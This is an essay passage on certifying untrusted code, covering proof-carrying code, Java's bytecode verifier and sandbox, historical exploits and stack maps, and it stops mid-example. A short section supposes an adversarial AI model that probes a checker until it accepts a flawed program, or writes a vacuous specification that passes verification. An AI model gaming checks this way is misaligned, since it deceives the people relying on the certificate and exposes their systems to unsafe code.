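# What proof-carrying code and mobile-code sandboxing teach about certifying untrusted AI code

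## Ways to accept code from a source you do not trust

Computers routinely run programs from sources their owners have no reason to trust. A web browser runs scripts from whatever site its user opens, and an operating system may load extensions from outside firms or from its own users. Mobile code, meaning a program that arrives over a network and runs on the receiving machine, became a pressing security problem in the mid-1990s, when browsers began to run applets, small Java programs that any web page could include. Some later systems confine an untrusted program in a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can reach. Others inspect the program before it starts. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in 1996, the program arrives with a formal proof that it is safe, and the receiving machine checks the proof. AI models now write a good deal of code,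 and some of the proofs, which raises the same question of trust.

### A stranger's packet filter in the kernel

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked out their proposal on a small example, the packet filter. This is a short routine that examines each packet arriving from the network and picks out the ones a particular application has asked for, such as a monitoring tool that wants only the traffic for one port. For speed, the filter runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of memory and devices. A program outside the kernel sees a packet only after the machine has copied it out of the kernel, while a filter inside can discard unwanted packets before most of that copying happens (McCanne and Jacobson 1992, *The BSD Packet Filter*). The kernel's developers cannot write all the filters themselves because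 they do not know in advance what each application will want.

The kernel has to run a stranger's filter with kernel privileges, and no hardware barrier separates the filter from the rest of the kernel's memory. A malicious filter could read another user's password from a buffer, or give its author administrator rights by overwriting the record of which user owns a process. It could also loop forever, freezing the machine while the kernel waited for it to return. Even a filter written in good faith can overwrite something vital if it contains one wrong offset.

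### The terms

The application that supplies the filter is the *code producer*, a term that covers any supplier of code, such as a programmer, a compiler, a website or an AI model. The kernel is the *code consumer*, the machine or organisation that must decide whether to run the code.

A *safety policy* is the consumer's precise statement of what the code must never do. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters had four rules. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory. It may write only to the scratch area. All its branches must jump forward, which rules out loops. It must not change certain processor registers whose contents the kernel needs afterwards. The policy does not require a filter to pick the right packets, so a filter that rejects every packet satisfies it.

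*Memory safety* is the property that code reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) gives the example of a program that has a window on the screen and a routine for decoding JPEG images. If the decoder is memory-safe and has no reference to the window, it cannot alter the window, and a reader can be sure of that without studying how the decoder works. If the decoder is not memory-safe, a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for an image) may be enough to alter the window. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, by twenty-one specialists from universities and industry, attributes about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major software to memory-safety errors and notes that a single error can give an attacker total control.

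*Type safety* means that code uses each value only in the ways its type permits. Necula and Lee's example is the file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. A type-safe program may pass the descriptor to the operating system, but it may not add one to it in the hope of reaching somebody else's file. Memory safety alone would not rule this out, because the addition touches no forbidden memory. Type errors can lead to memory errors, though. In *type confusion*, a program treats a value of one type as another. If an attacker can make a program treat an integer of their choice as a memory address, they may be able to read or write anywhere in memory.

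The *checker* is the program the consumer uses to accept or reject code. It is *sound* if it never accepts code that breaks the policy, and *complete* if it never rejects code that obeys the policy. Suppose the policy requires only that a filter finish. A checker that accepts only forward branches is sound, because code that only moves forward must reach its end. It is incomplete, because it rejects a filter with a loop that runs ten times and stops.

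The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a Java program, this includes the Java runtime, which is often written in C or C++, languages without memory safety.

### Four ways to decide

The consumer can decide whether to accept code by checking who wrote it. The producer signs the program with a secret key, and the consumer checks that the signature matches the program and belongs to someone on its list. Apart from managing keys, this takes little work, all of it done by the producer, and the program runs at full speed. But the consumer has to trust the signer's honesty, competence and care with the key. Lee's *Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code* (2004) objects that this is trust in personal authority and has nothing to do with the program's properties. Anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*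 (1997) adds that even trusted people, and the compilers they write, make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Adam Chlipala's *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes how a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and slipped in a vulnerability that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. Checking the code's origin would not have revealed the problem, since the code did come from the package's maintainer.

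Confinement requires no information about the code's author. The kernel can interpret the filter one instruction at a time, test every memory access and stop the filter when one falls out of bounds. A faster method, software fault isolation, adds instructions to the native code that force its memory accesses and jumps into a fixed region. Both methods add work every time the program runs, and the consumer must trust the interpreter or whatever checks that the added instructions are in place. Necula and Lee measured interpreted filters running about ten times slower than proof-carrying ones, and put the overhead of fault isolation at up to 20 per cent. Confinement works even on code that nobody understands, but it responds only once the program misbehaves. As Chlipala observes, a sandbox that detects misbehaviour can often do no more than halt the program, and sandboxes do not typically prevent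 leaks through side channels such as the time a computation takes.

The consumer can also analyse the program on arrival. Java's bytecode verifier does this by inferring the types of the program's values before it starts. The consumer does this work once and must trust its analyser. Properties established by the analysis need no checks at run time, but Java's verifier does not establish that every array access stays within the array, so those checks remain. The consumer could instead run a full theorem prover on each program. Lee calls that option flexible and powerful but extraordinarily hard. The prover, which is large and intricate, would also become part of the trusted computing base.

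Proof-carrying code leaves the hard part, proving that the program obeys the policy, to the producer. The consumer computes a *verification condition* from the program, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. The consumer must trust the proof checker, the procedure that computes the formula, the axioms that proofs may use, and the underlying machine, but not the producer or its tools. The check took a few milliseconds for the packet filters, and the program then runs with no added tests. If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program also has a valid proof and still obeys the policy.

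These categories overlap in practice. The original packet-filter interpreter also quickly checked before execution that all branches went forward. The line between analysis and proof is blurred too. In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula counts the type declarations in Java bytecode as a modest form of proof-carrying code, because they travel with the code and make it easier to check. At the other extreme, the producer supplies every detail of the proof and the consumer needs only a minimal checker. In *Mobile code security*, Rubin and Geer (1998) compared sandboxes, signatures, firewalls and proof-carrying code and concluded that a combination was probably best. Most later systems adopted roughly that approach.

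### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which applies one rule from a fixed list. A program checks the proof by confirming that each rule applies where the proof uses it. Finding a proof requires choosing the steps. A computer could try every possible proof in order of length, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and if no proof exists, the search never ends.

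Suppose a routine reads a packet eight bytes at a time, starting at position *i* = 0. Each round, it stops if *i* equals the packet's length *n*; otherwise it reads the eight bytes that begin at *i* and adds 8 to *i*. The kernel guarantees that *n* is a multiple of 8, so every read falls inside the packet. A proof of this has to cover packets of any length, so it cannot check the loop one round at a time. It needs an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every round, and finding one takes ingenuity.

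The invariant that works is "*i* ≤ *n*, and *i* is a multiple of 8". If the loop has not stopped, *i* < *n*. Since *i* and *n* are then different multiples of 8, they are at least 8 apart, so *i* + 8 ≤ *n*, the read is safe, and the invariant holds again for the next round. The more obvious invariant, *i* ≤ *n*, is true but too weak, because it allows *i* to be *n* − 3, in which case the read would run past the end. Somebody had to think of the clause about multiples, but once it is there, the checker has only a few lines of arithmetic to confirm.

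Necula and Lee's prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find the proof for a packet filter, and their checker took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to verify a proof. The filters had no loops. For a routine with a loop, they wrote the loop invariant by hand because their prover could not find it. They also warned that a proof can in principle be exponentially larger than its program, and a checker has to read all of it.

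### Why a sound checker rejects some safe programs

No checker can always give an answer and accept exactly the safe programs. If one existed, someone could take any program that touches only its own memory and add a final instruction that writes to a forbidden address. The new program would break the policy if and only if the original finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. A checker that always answers must therefore be wrong about some programs, and a sound one, which never accepts unsafe code, must reject some safe programs. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle search all their states, but there are far too many to search in practice.

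Proofs do not remove the limit, because some safe programs have no proof in the consumer's logic and others have one that the producer cannot find. The producer can change the program instead. Necula and Lee suggest adding a run-time check where the proof is difficult. If the loop above compared *i* + 8 with *n* before each read, the proof that the read is safe would not need the clause about multiples, but the routine would run slightly slower. Under any sound checker, honest producers have to rewrite some safe programs or accept slower code.

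### How to judge a system, and what an AI producer changes

A soundness theorem covers a mathematical model, and attackers work on the product. The history of Java, of proof-carrying code, of Native Client and WebAssembly (two systems for running compiled code in browsers) and of eBPF (which runs users' extensions in the Linux kernel) therefore calls for the same four questions:

1. Was the system in wide use against hostile code? A checker that only its inventors ever attacked has not had much of a test.
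2. Did the checker hold, or did somebody get code past it that broke the policy?
3. What broke around it? The runtime, a compiler behind the checker or the processor may fail while the checker does exactly what its designers intended.
4. Why did it spread, or why did it end? The reasons may have little to do with security.

The adversary of the 1990s was a person who wrote an applet by hand, and perhaps a few variants. An AI model can write more code than any team of reviewers can read, which undermines schemes that leave doubtful cases to human judgement. It may also be better than most programmers at finding flaws. Given a copy of the checker, it could try thousands of nearly valid programs until the checker accepted one.

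AI can also write proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that mechanising proofs has always taken enormous human effort. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) relayed a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, partly because language models make its notoriously difficult tools easier to use. Easier proof-writing would reduce what Necula and Lee saw as one of the most serious obstacles to their scheme. But in their design the consumer wrote the safety policy, and the producer supplied only the code and the proof. If a model also writes the *specification*, the formal statement of what the program must do or avoid, it can choose one that is easy to meet. The result could be a *vacuous certificate*, which passes the checker but proves nothing the consumer needed. For example,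 an adversarial model might correctly prove that its filter writes only to memory it is entitled to use, but define "entitled" to include the whole kernel.

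## Java's bytecode verifier and sandbox, from 1995 to retirement

Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 as part of its own web browser, HotJava, and Netscape soon licensed it for Navigator, then the leading browser. Both browsers ran a page's applets as soon as the page opened, so anybody who followed a link might be running a hostile stranger's program. Sun's engineers had planned for this and designed Java to analyze code before it ran and confine it while it ran. Java still uses the analysis thirty years later, but has dropped the confinement.

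### Class loaders, the verifier and the security manager

A Java compiler produces *bytecode*, instructions for an imaginary computer called the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). A program on each real computer imitates this machine. The JVM keeps intermediate results on an operand stack and longer-lived values in numbered local variables. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and leaves its result there. Bytecode travels in class files, each containing one class, the unit into which programmers divide a Java program.

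Three components handled an incoming applet. The *class loader* turned the bytes of each class file into a class inside the running JVM. It kept classes from different sources in separate namespaces, so an applet could not pass off its own class as a system class of the same name. The *bytecode verifier* checked before the code ran that every instruction would receive values of the types it required. The *security manager* controlled access to files, network connections and other resources at run time. According to *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Race, 2025), an applet could not access the user's files without permission and could connect only to the computer that had supplied it.

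The security manager was an ordinary Java object that methods in Java's standard library had to consult before each sensitive operation. If a library author forgot the call, the operation went ahead. The manager's settings were in private fields, which only Java's type rules protected from applets. Relying on types instead of separate memory areas made Java faster and easier to build into other software, according to *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996). This reliance also meant that a type error could disable the security manager altogether.

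*You're Not My Type*, a section of McGraw and Felten's book *Securing Java* (1999), shows how an applet can use type confusion to break Java's security. Class T has one field of type SecurityManager, and class U has one field of type MyObject, a class the attacker wrote. Suppose an applet obtains two references to the same memory, one of type T and one of type U. It stores the security manager in the field through the T reference and reads the field back through the U reference. The JVM now treats the security manager as a MyObject, so the applet can overwrite the manager's private fields. A team at Princeton built a toolkit that turned any type confusion into a full break of Java's security, but did not release the toolkit to the public.

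The verifier could not do all the type checking before a program ran. Java lets a program pass an array of Integers to a method that expects an array of Objects, and the method may then try to store a String in it. The verifier cannot determine which kind of array the method will receive, so the JVM has to check each such store at run time. Security therefore depended on the runtime as well as the verifier.

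### The verifier's data-flow algorithm

The verifier works through each method symbolically, with types in place of values. For every instruction it records the type of each stack slot and each local variable just before that instruction runs. Gal, Probst and Franz (2003), in *A Denial of Service Attack on the Java Bytecode Verifier*, give the algorithm in Sun's JVM, which amounts to this:

1. Record the types on entry to the method, and mark the first instruction as changed.
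2. Go through the instructions in order. At each changed one, check that the recorded types suit the instruction and work out the types it will leave behind.
3. Pass those types to every instruction that could run next. If one of them already has types from another route, merge the two. If the record alters, mark that instruction as changed.
4. Repeat the sweep until nothing changes.

Merging two classes gives their closest common ancestor in the class hierarchy. Merging a number with an object reference gives a slot that later instructions may overwrite but not read. The verifier also checks that the stack never overflows or underflows, that every jump lands on the start of an instruction in the same method, and that no instruction reads a variable before the program sets it.

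For example, a method might receive a flag in variable 0, an Integer in variable 1 and a String in variable 2. It uses the flag to pick one of the two objects, then calls `Integer.intValue` on that object. This call returns the number inside an Integer and works on no other type.

| No. | Instruction | Types on the stack beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | push variable 0 (the flag) | none |
| 2 | if it is zero, jump to 5 | int |
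| 3 | push variable 1 | none |
| 4 | jump to 6 | Integer |
| 5 | push variable 2 | none |
| 6 | call `Integer.intValue` | Integer from 4, String from 5; merged, Object |
| 7 | return the result | not reached |

Instruction 4 passes the type Integer to instruction 6, and instruction 5 then passes it String. The verifier merges the two types into Object, because in Java's hierarchy Integer is a kind of Number, and Number and String are both kinds of Object. The call requires an Integer, so the verifier rejects the class, which prevents the program from reading part of a String as if it were a number.

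One sweep is enough here, but a backward jump can require more. Suppose the code that pushes the String came after the call and jumped back to it. On the first sweep, the verifier would find only an Integer on the stack and accept the call. It would then reach the code that pushes the String, merge the two types, mark the call as changed, and reject it on the second sweep. The process always ends, because merging can only move a type up the hierarchy.

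The verifier ignores the flag's value, so it rejects the method even if every caller sets the flag to 1 and the String never reaches the call. The programmer can avoid the rejection by adding a cast, an instruction that tests the object's class at run time and raises an error if it is not an Integer. After the cast, the verifier records the type as Integer and accepts the call.

### Flaws in the early versions

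Dean and colleagues examined HotJava and Navigator soon after their release and found faults in several components. One fault was in how the browser enforced the rule that an applet could connect only to its own server. The browser looked up the addresses of the applet's server and of the computer the applet was trying to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But an attacker's name server could supply the second list and include both the applet's server and any machine behind the victim's firewall.

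The attack on the type system began with class loaders. An applet must not create one, because a class loader decides which class a name refers to. Java's designers had made the ClassLoader constructor (the code that sets up a new object) raise a security error when an applet called it. The Java language requires every subclass to call that constructor first, and doesn't let it catch the error and carry on. But the verifier accepted bytecode that caught the error and carried on, which gave the applet a working class loader.

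The applet could use its own class loader to make the name C refer to one class in part A of its code and a different class in part B. When A passed B an object of class C, B treated it as an instance of the other class, whose fields had different types. The verifier did not detect the mismatch because Java only loosely tied class names to actual classes.

Dean and colleagues put much of the blame on Sun's design. Java had no formal security policy and no identified trusted computing base. Nobody could prove the verifier correct, because the type system it was supposed to enforce had no formal description.

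Without such a description, the verifier was also hard to test. The Kimera project at the University of Washington wrote its own verifier and compared it with the commercial ones. The team altered a small number of class files by simple rules and ran the results through several verifiers. If the verdicts differed, at least one verifier was probably wrong. This meant nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. *Verifying the Verifier*, another section of *Securing Java*, points out that the method could not reveal a mistake that all the verifiers made.

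In April 1997 the project announced 24 flaws in Sun's verifier and 17 in Microsoft's, with ten common to both. *Security Flaws in SUN JDK 1.1.1 and 1.0.2* (Sirer, McDirmid and Bershad, 1997) lists the Sun flaws, which the project found by testing only a few thousand altered files. The worst flaw let an applet store a number where the JVM expected an object reference, and so create a pointer to any object. Sun had fixed it by version 1.1.1 of its Java development kit (JDK), but 15 of the 24 flaws remained in that version. One of these let a method take more arguments than it declared room for, and Sun issued a patch. Others had no known exploit, such as allowing a method to be both protected and private. The total may also overstate the danger to browsers, because the results for version 1.0.2 came from a test tool that Sun later called unreliable for judging applets.

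Two years later, Karsten Sohr at the University of Marburg found that in some circumstances the verifier did not check all the code the JVM loaded. Unverified code could then cause type confusion. McGraw and Felten (1999) reported in *Security Hole in Java 2 (and JDK 1.1.x)* that an attack written in the laboratory could take over the machine of anyone who viewed a malicious web page. The attack worked against Sun's then-current versions and Netscape 4, but not against Microsoft's JVM.

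### What formal descriptions corrected

Sun had described the verifier in about 20 pages of English and in the source code. When Raymie Stata and Martín Abadi tried to replace the English with typing rules, they found that the two descriptions disagreed. Their paper, *A Type System for Java Bytecode Subroutines* (1998), covered only nine instructions, whereas real bytecode has around 200. For those nine, they proved that a program obeying the rules stops only when it reaches the halt instruction, never because an instruction received the wrong kind of value or a jump went out of bounds.

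Stata and Abadi studied the hardest part of the verifier, its handling of subroutines. A subroutine is a block of bytecode that several places in a method share. Compilers used subroutines to avoid duplicating clean-up code. When a subroutine finishes, it jumps to the address stored in a local variable, so the verifier must make sure that the variable still holds the right return address. The verifier must also let callers keep values of different types in the variables that the subroutine doesn't use. The English specification forbade a subroutine to call itself, but Sun's code permitted it in some cases. Stata and Abadi thought this was harmless but recommended correcting the code because no Java compiler needed the feature. Java's designers eventually banned subroutines from new class files.

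Alessandro Coglio and Allen Goldberg found more serious errors the same way, while writing a formal specification. Their paper, *Type safety in the JVM* (2001), describes four bugs, all of which let one class impersonate another of the same name. One bug occurred when the verifier merged two classes and recorded only the *name* of their common ancestor, say Sup. A custom class loader could supply a different class, also named Sup, to the code under inspection. Because the names matched, the verifier let the code read a field of Sup. In their test program, the field held 123.456 and the code read it as the integer 1,123,477,881.

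Exploiting these bugs required permission to create class loaders, which ordinary applets did not have. Coglio and Goldberg could not say whether Sun's specification or its code was at fault, because the English wording allowed both readings. They observed that writing a formal model often reveals such flaws before anyone tries to prove anything about it. In the case of the merge bug, Sun's verifier had access to the actual ancestor class but did not use it.

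### Stack maps

In a further attack, which exploited no bug, Gal and colleagues wrote valid bytecode that the verifier would accept only after an enormous amount of work. The verifier can carry type information forward through a whole method in a single sweep, but it may carry information backward only one block of code per sweep. They arranged the blocks so that the types in each one depended on the block after it. Doubling the number of blocks then doubled both the number of sweeps and the length of each sweep, so the time grew with the square of the method's size.

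Java limits a method to 65,536 bytes. Verifying a method of that size took about 40 seconds on a fast desktop computer of 2003, and the researchers estimated that twenty such methods would take about a quarter of an hour. Their demonstration applet fitted in an archive of less than 3 kilobytes because its repetitive code compressed well. It kept test machines busy for minutes or hours, and many browsers gave the user no way to stop it. A time limit on verification would also have rejected some legitimate programs.

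The K Virtual Machine, Sun's small JVM for phones and similar devices, already used one remedy. Its class files include a *stack map*, which lists the types on the stack and in the variables at every point that a jump or an error handler can reach. The verifier goes through each method once, instead of repeatedly to discover these types, and checks at each such point that the types it has worked out fit those in the map.

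In the earlier example, the class file would need an entry for instruction 6. A dishonest producer might write that the stack holds an Integer there. The verifier would then find that instruction 5 leaves a String, which does not fit the entry, and reject the class. If the producer writes Object instead, both branches fit, but the verifier rejects the call because it needs an Integer. No entry gets the bad call past the verifier, so the consumer does not have to trust whoever wrote the map.

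In 1998, Eva Rose and Kristoffer Høgsbro Rose proposed lightweight bytecode verification, in which the producer sends the result of the type analysis along with the code. Sun used it in the K Virtual Machine from 2000 and brought it to desktop Java in 2006 with Java 6, which introduced version 50 of the class-file format. The new check was at first optional in practice, because the JVM could fall back to the old algorithm if a version 50 file failed it. A specification document from OpenJDK (2022), the open-source project that develops Java, still describes this fallback. In 2011, Java 7 removed the fallback for the class-file version it introduced. JVMs still needed the old algorithm for older files, however, so an attacker could select that algorithm by labelling a class with an earlier version number.

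Gal and colleagues call the stack map a very specific case of proof-carrying code. The producer does the expensive analysis, and the consumer checks the result in time proportional to the length of the code. Stata and Abadi had already noted that security depends only on the checking, since working out the types is a separate task that anyone can do. Stack maps became one of the most widely deployed certificates in computing, largely because programmers don't have to do anything to produce them. The compiler has already worked out the types and writes the map automatically.

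This convenience comes with a fixed and modest policy. A stack map helps establish type safety and little else, so the Java virtual machine must still check array bounds at run time. The class loaders, the runtime and the standard library also remain in the trusted computing base, and most of the later attacks on Java went through those parts.

### Where 87 exploits got in

In 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 600,000 Macs, many of them through a flaw in Java's standard library. A library class for shared arrays wrote directly to memory without the usual check on what type of object an array may hold. An attacker could give it an array of the wrong type and cause a type confusion with bytecode that the verifier correctly accepted. In January 2013, after criminals began exploiting another flaw, the US government's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

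The largest study of such attacks, *An in-depth study of more than ten years of Java exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016), collected 87 publicly available exploits. Of these, 52 came from the research firm Security Explorations, 22 from the security-testing toolkit Metasploit, and the rest from smaller online collections. The researchers ran each exploit on the Java version it targeted, discarded those that did not work, reduced the others to their essential lines and merged duplicates. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely.

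By then, when code tried to open a file, the JVM checked that every class in the chain of method calls leading to the request had permission. This stopped an applet from using a trusted library class to open the file for it. But some library methods checked only their immediate caller. One was `Class.forName`, which loads a class by name. An applet that called it directly couldn't load the library's internal classes, but if the applet could get a trusted class to make the call, `Class.forName` would load any class. Security researchers call a trusted program that an attacker can misuse in this way a *confused deputy*.

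The study sorted the methods of attack into nine weaknesses, and one exploit could use several.

| Weakness | Exploits using it, of 61 |
|---|---|
| Using internal library classes that are off limits to applets | 32 |
| Loading classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Creating a new class with full permissions | 31 |
| Reaching private methods and fields through reflection, Java's facility for inspecting running code | 28 |
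| Confused deputies | 22 |
| Methods that check only their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Type confusion, or flaws in rebuilding objects from stored data | 9 |
| Running the attacker's code with full permissions | 7 |

Holzinger and colleagues then grouped the exploits by how they combined these weaknesses. In 31 of them, the attacker obtained an internal library class and used it, typically to create a new class with full permissions that switched off the security manager. Another 28 needed only one weakness. The remaining two broke the protection of private fields.

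The study does not count attacks on the verifier separately. A verifier failure would normally produce type confusion, which only four of the 61 exploits used, two of them together with flaws in rebuilding stored objects. Four is a rough upper estimate of attacks on the verifier, because type confusion can also start in the library, as it did with Flashback. Nearly all the other 57 exploits went through the trusted library or the permission checks. Even so, criminals widely exploited CVE-2012-1723, a 2012 flaw in which the verifier failed to check the types in some field accesses properly.

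More than half the original collection came from one firm, which may have favoured certain kinds of exploit, so these proportions partly reflect who was looking for bugs. The sample is also weak evidence of how often criminals used each exploit. Still, the library was a much larger target than the verifier, and it kept growing. The first release of Java 7 barred applets from four groups of internal classes, and a 2016 release of Java 8 barred them from 47. Vendors often patched a particular hole without fixing its cause, so attackers could switch to a similar flaw. One exploit from 2013 needed only minor changes to work on a 2016 version of Java.

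### Signed code and ActiveX

Java's main rival in the browser, Microsoft's ActiveX controls, had no sandbox. Introduced in 1996, they were native Windows programs that a web page could install, and once running they could do anything the user could. Microsoft relied on code signing. The browser showed the user who had signed the control and asked whether to run it. That same year the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated the weakness of this arrangement with Exploder, a control that shut down the computer of anyone who accepted it, even though its signature was valid and correctly identified its author.

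Sun soon borrowed the idea of signing code for a different reason. Businesses wanted applets that could open files and print documents, which the sandbox prevented. Signed applets could use the same resources as programs installed on the machine, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal that recounts the security manager's history. In 1998 Java 1.2 let users grant particular permissions to particular code, but in practice most people could only click "yes" or "no".

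After the attacks of 2012 and 2013, Oracle, which had bought Sun, relied even more on signatures. From January 2014, Java blocked unsigned applets by default unless the user had made an exception, even though the sandbox existed to handle applets from strangers.

### The end of applets and the security manager

Browser makers were meanwhile dropping the plug-in mechanism that Java relied on. Chrome removed it in 2015 and Firefox in 2017, and Microsoft's new Edge browser supported neither Java applets nor ActiveX. Oracle dropped its own browser plug-in from JDK 11 in 2018, but the programming interface for applets remained until JDK 26 in March 2026. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) proposed removing the interface, noting that neither current browsers nor recent JDKs supported applets. According to Race, updates to the much older JDK 8 still support them for the increasingly rare cases where someone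 uses a legacy browser.

Without applets, the security manager had lost its main purpose. Oracle's engineers deprecated it in Java 17 in 2021, warning developers to stop relying on it. *JEP 411* argued that it did not address the threats that now mattered. It could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on an industry list from 2020, many of which involve hostile data sent to benign programs. It also could not prevent attacks that exploit speculative execution in processors.

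The security manager was also hard to use. A developer who wanted to stop a program from reading files outside one directory had to find and list every other permission the program needed, because there was no way to restrict files alone. Developers also had to grant a library's permissions to the application that called it, even if the application didn't need them itself. Many developers gave up and granted every permission. The checks also slowed programs down, so Java left the security manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

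The security manager became harder for Java's own developers to maintain. Java 1.0's standard library had eight packages, so it was feasible to have each sensitive operation consult the security manager. By the time of Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable it, more than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges temporarily to do routine work. For example, getting the current time could require the library to read a time-zone file that the application had no permission to open. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods to support a feature that hardly anyone enabled.

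JDK 24 permanently disabled the security manager in March 2025, and Oracle offered no replacement inside Java. Mullan and Buckley recommend confining the whole Java process from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own sandboxes. This gives up the old design's ability, at least in principle, to run trusted and untrusted code in one process with different permissions. It also means that a thousand library methods no longer have to perform every permission check correctly.

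JVMs still use the bytecode verifier to check the types in application code before running it, even though users now install most of that code deliberately. A type error introduced by a faulty compiler or a tool that rewrites bytecode can be as dangerous as one in a hostile applet. Java's developers have been making the check harder to avoid. JDK 27 removes two long-standing command-line options that let users switch verification off, usually to make programs start faster, according to Inside Java (2026), the Java team's news site.

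## How proof-carrying code works, 1996 to 1998

Java's verifier could enforce only properties that Java's type system could express, and it worked only on bytecode, which the receiving machine still had to interpret or compile. In October 1996, Necula and Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, presented proof-carrying code, which works on native machine code and lets the consumer write its own policy in logic. Their paper won the best-paper award at that year's symposium on operating-system design.

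Standard ML, a programming language whose formal definition comes with a theorem that every program passing the type checker is safe, inspired Necula and Lee. If someone compiles a Standard ML program to machine code and discards the source, the types are lost too, and the recipient can no longer check them. Necula and Lee proposed sending a proof instead. The producer computes a formula called the code's verification condition and proves it. The consumer must recompute the formula from the code it received, because a producer who could choose the formula would send a trivial one with a one-line proof.

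### The policy

A policy has three parts. The *verification-condition generator* turns code into a formula. The *axioms* and proof rules are the only steps a proof may use. The *precondition* describes what the consumer guarantees when it calls the code, such as which register holds the address of a packet. A policy can also include a *postcondition*, which must hold when the code returns.

To define safety exactly, Necula and Lee described an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor of the time. Before each load from an address *a*, the imaginary machine tests whether *readable(a)* is true, and before each store it tests *writable(a)*. Both require *a* to be a multiple of 8. If a test fails, the machine has no next step and is stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such tests, but if a proof shows that all of them would succeed, leaving them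 out changes nothing. (The model also omits the processor's caches and timing.)

Programs for the imaginary machine can refer to only eleven registers, r0 to r10, all of which a routine may freely overwrite. They cannot refer to the kernel's other registers, so those are safe without any proof.

The generator uses a method that Robert Floyd published in 1967. It starts at the last instruction and works back to the first, computing what must be true just before each instruction for the rest of the program to run safely. In the table below, *Q* is the condition computed for the next instruction, *M*[*a*] is the content of memory at address *a*, and ⊕ is the processor's addition, which wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

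| Instruction | Effect | Condition before it |
|---|---|---|
| ADDQ s, n, d | put s ⊕ n in register d | *Q*, with s ⊕ n in place of d |
| LDQ d, n(s) | load d from address s ⊕ n | readable(s ⊕ n) ∧ *Q*, with *M*[s ⊕ n] in place of d |
| STQ s, n(d) | store s at address d ⊕ n | writable(d ⊕ n) ∧ *Q*, with the updated memory in place of *M* |
| BEQ s, L | jump to L if s is zero | (s = 0 ⇒ the condition at L) ∧ (s ≠ 0 ⇒ *Q*) |
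| RET | return to the consumer | the postcondition |

Substitution turns a requirement that must hold after an assignment into one that must hold before it. If writable(r1) must hold after an instruction that sets r1 to r0 ⊕ 8, then writable(r0 ⊕ 8) must hold before it. Each load or store adds a requirement, and a branch keeps the requirements of both paths, each under the assumption that the program takes that path. Because every branch jumps forward, a single backward pass reaches each branch's target before the branch itself.

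### A seven-instruction program

The paper's worked example is a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user process. Each entry has two words, a tag followed by a data word. A process may install a routine in the kernel that works on its own entry, and the kernel calls the routine with the address of that entry in r0. The routine may read both words, but it may write only the data word, and only if the tag is not zero. It may not access any other entry.

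Hardware memory protection cannot enforce this policy, because it works on much larger blocks than single words. According to Necula and Lee, Java's bytecode types cannot express it either, since permission to write one word depends on the value in another. In logic, the precondition takes four clauses:

- r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0, meaning that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value
- readable(r0)
- readable(r0 ⊕ 8)
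- *M*[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)

The routine adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. The postcondition is *true*, so the policy requires nothing of the final state. The right-hand column shows the conditions, which the generator computes from the bottom row up. The symbol ⊖ stands for the processor's subtraction.

| Line | Instruction | Purpose | Condition just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
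| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | address of data word into r1 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (*M*[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)) |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | data word into r0 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (*M*[r1 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | tag into r2 | readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (*M*[r1 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add 1 to the data | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
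| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | skip the store if the tag is zero | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data back | writable(r1) |
| 7 | L1: RET | return | *true* |

The branch on line 5 also contributes a clause for the other route, "if the tag is zero, then *true*", which the table leaves out to save space. With that clause restored, the *safety predicate*, Necula and Lee's name for the complete formula, is that for every value of r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies these four conjuncts (clauses joined by "and"):

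1. readable(r0 ⊕ 8)
2. readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8)
3. *M*[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] = 0 ⇒ *true*
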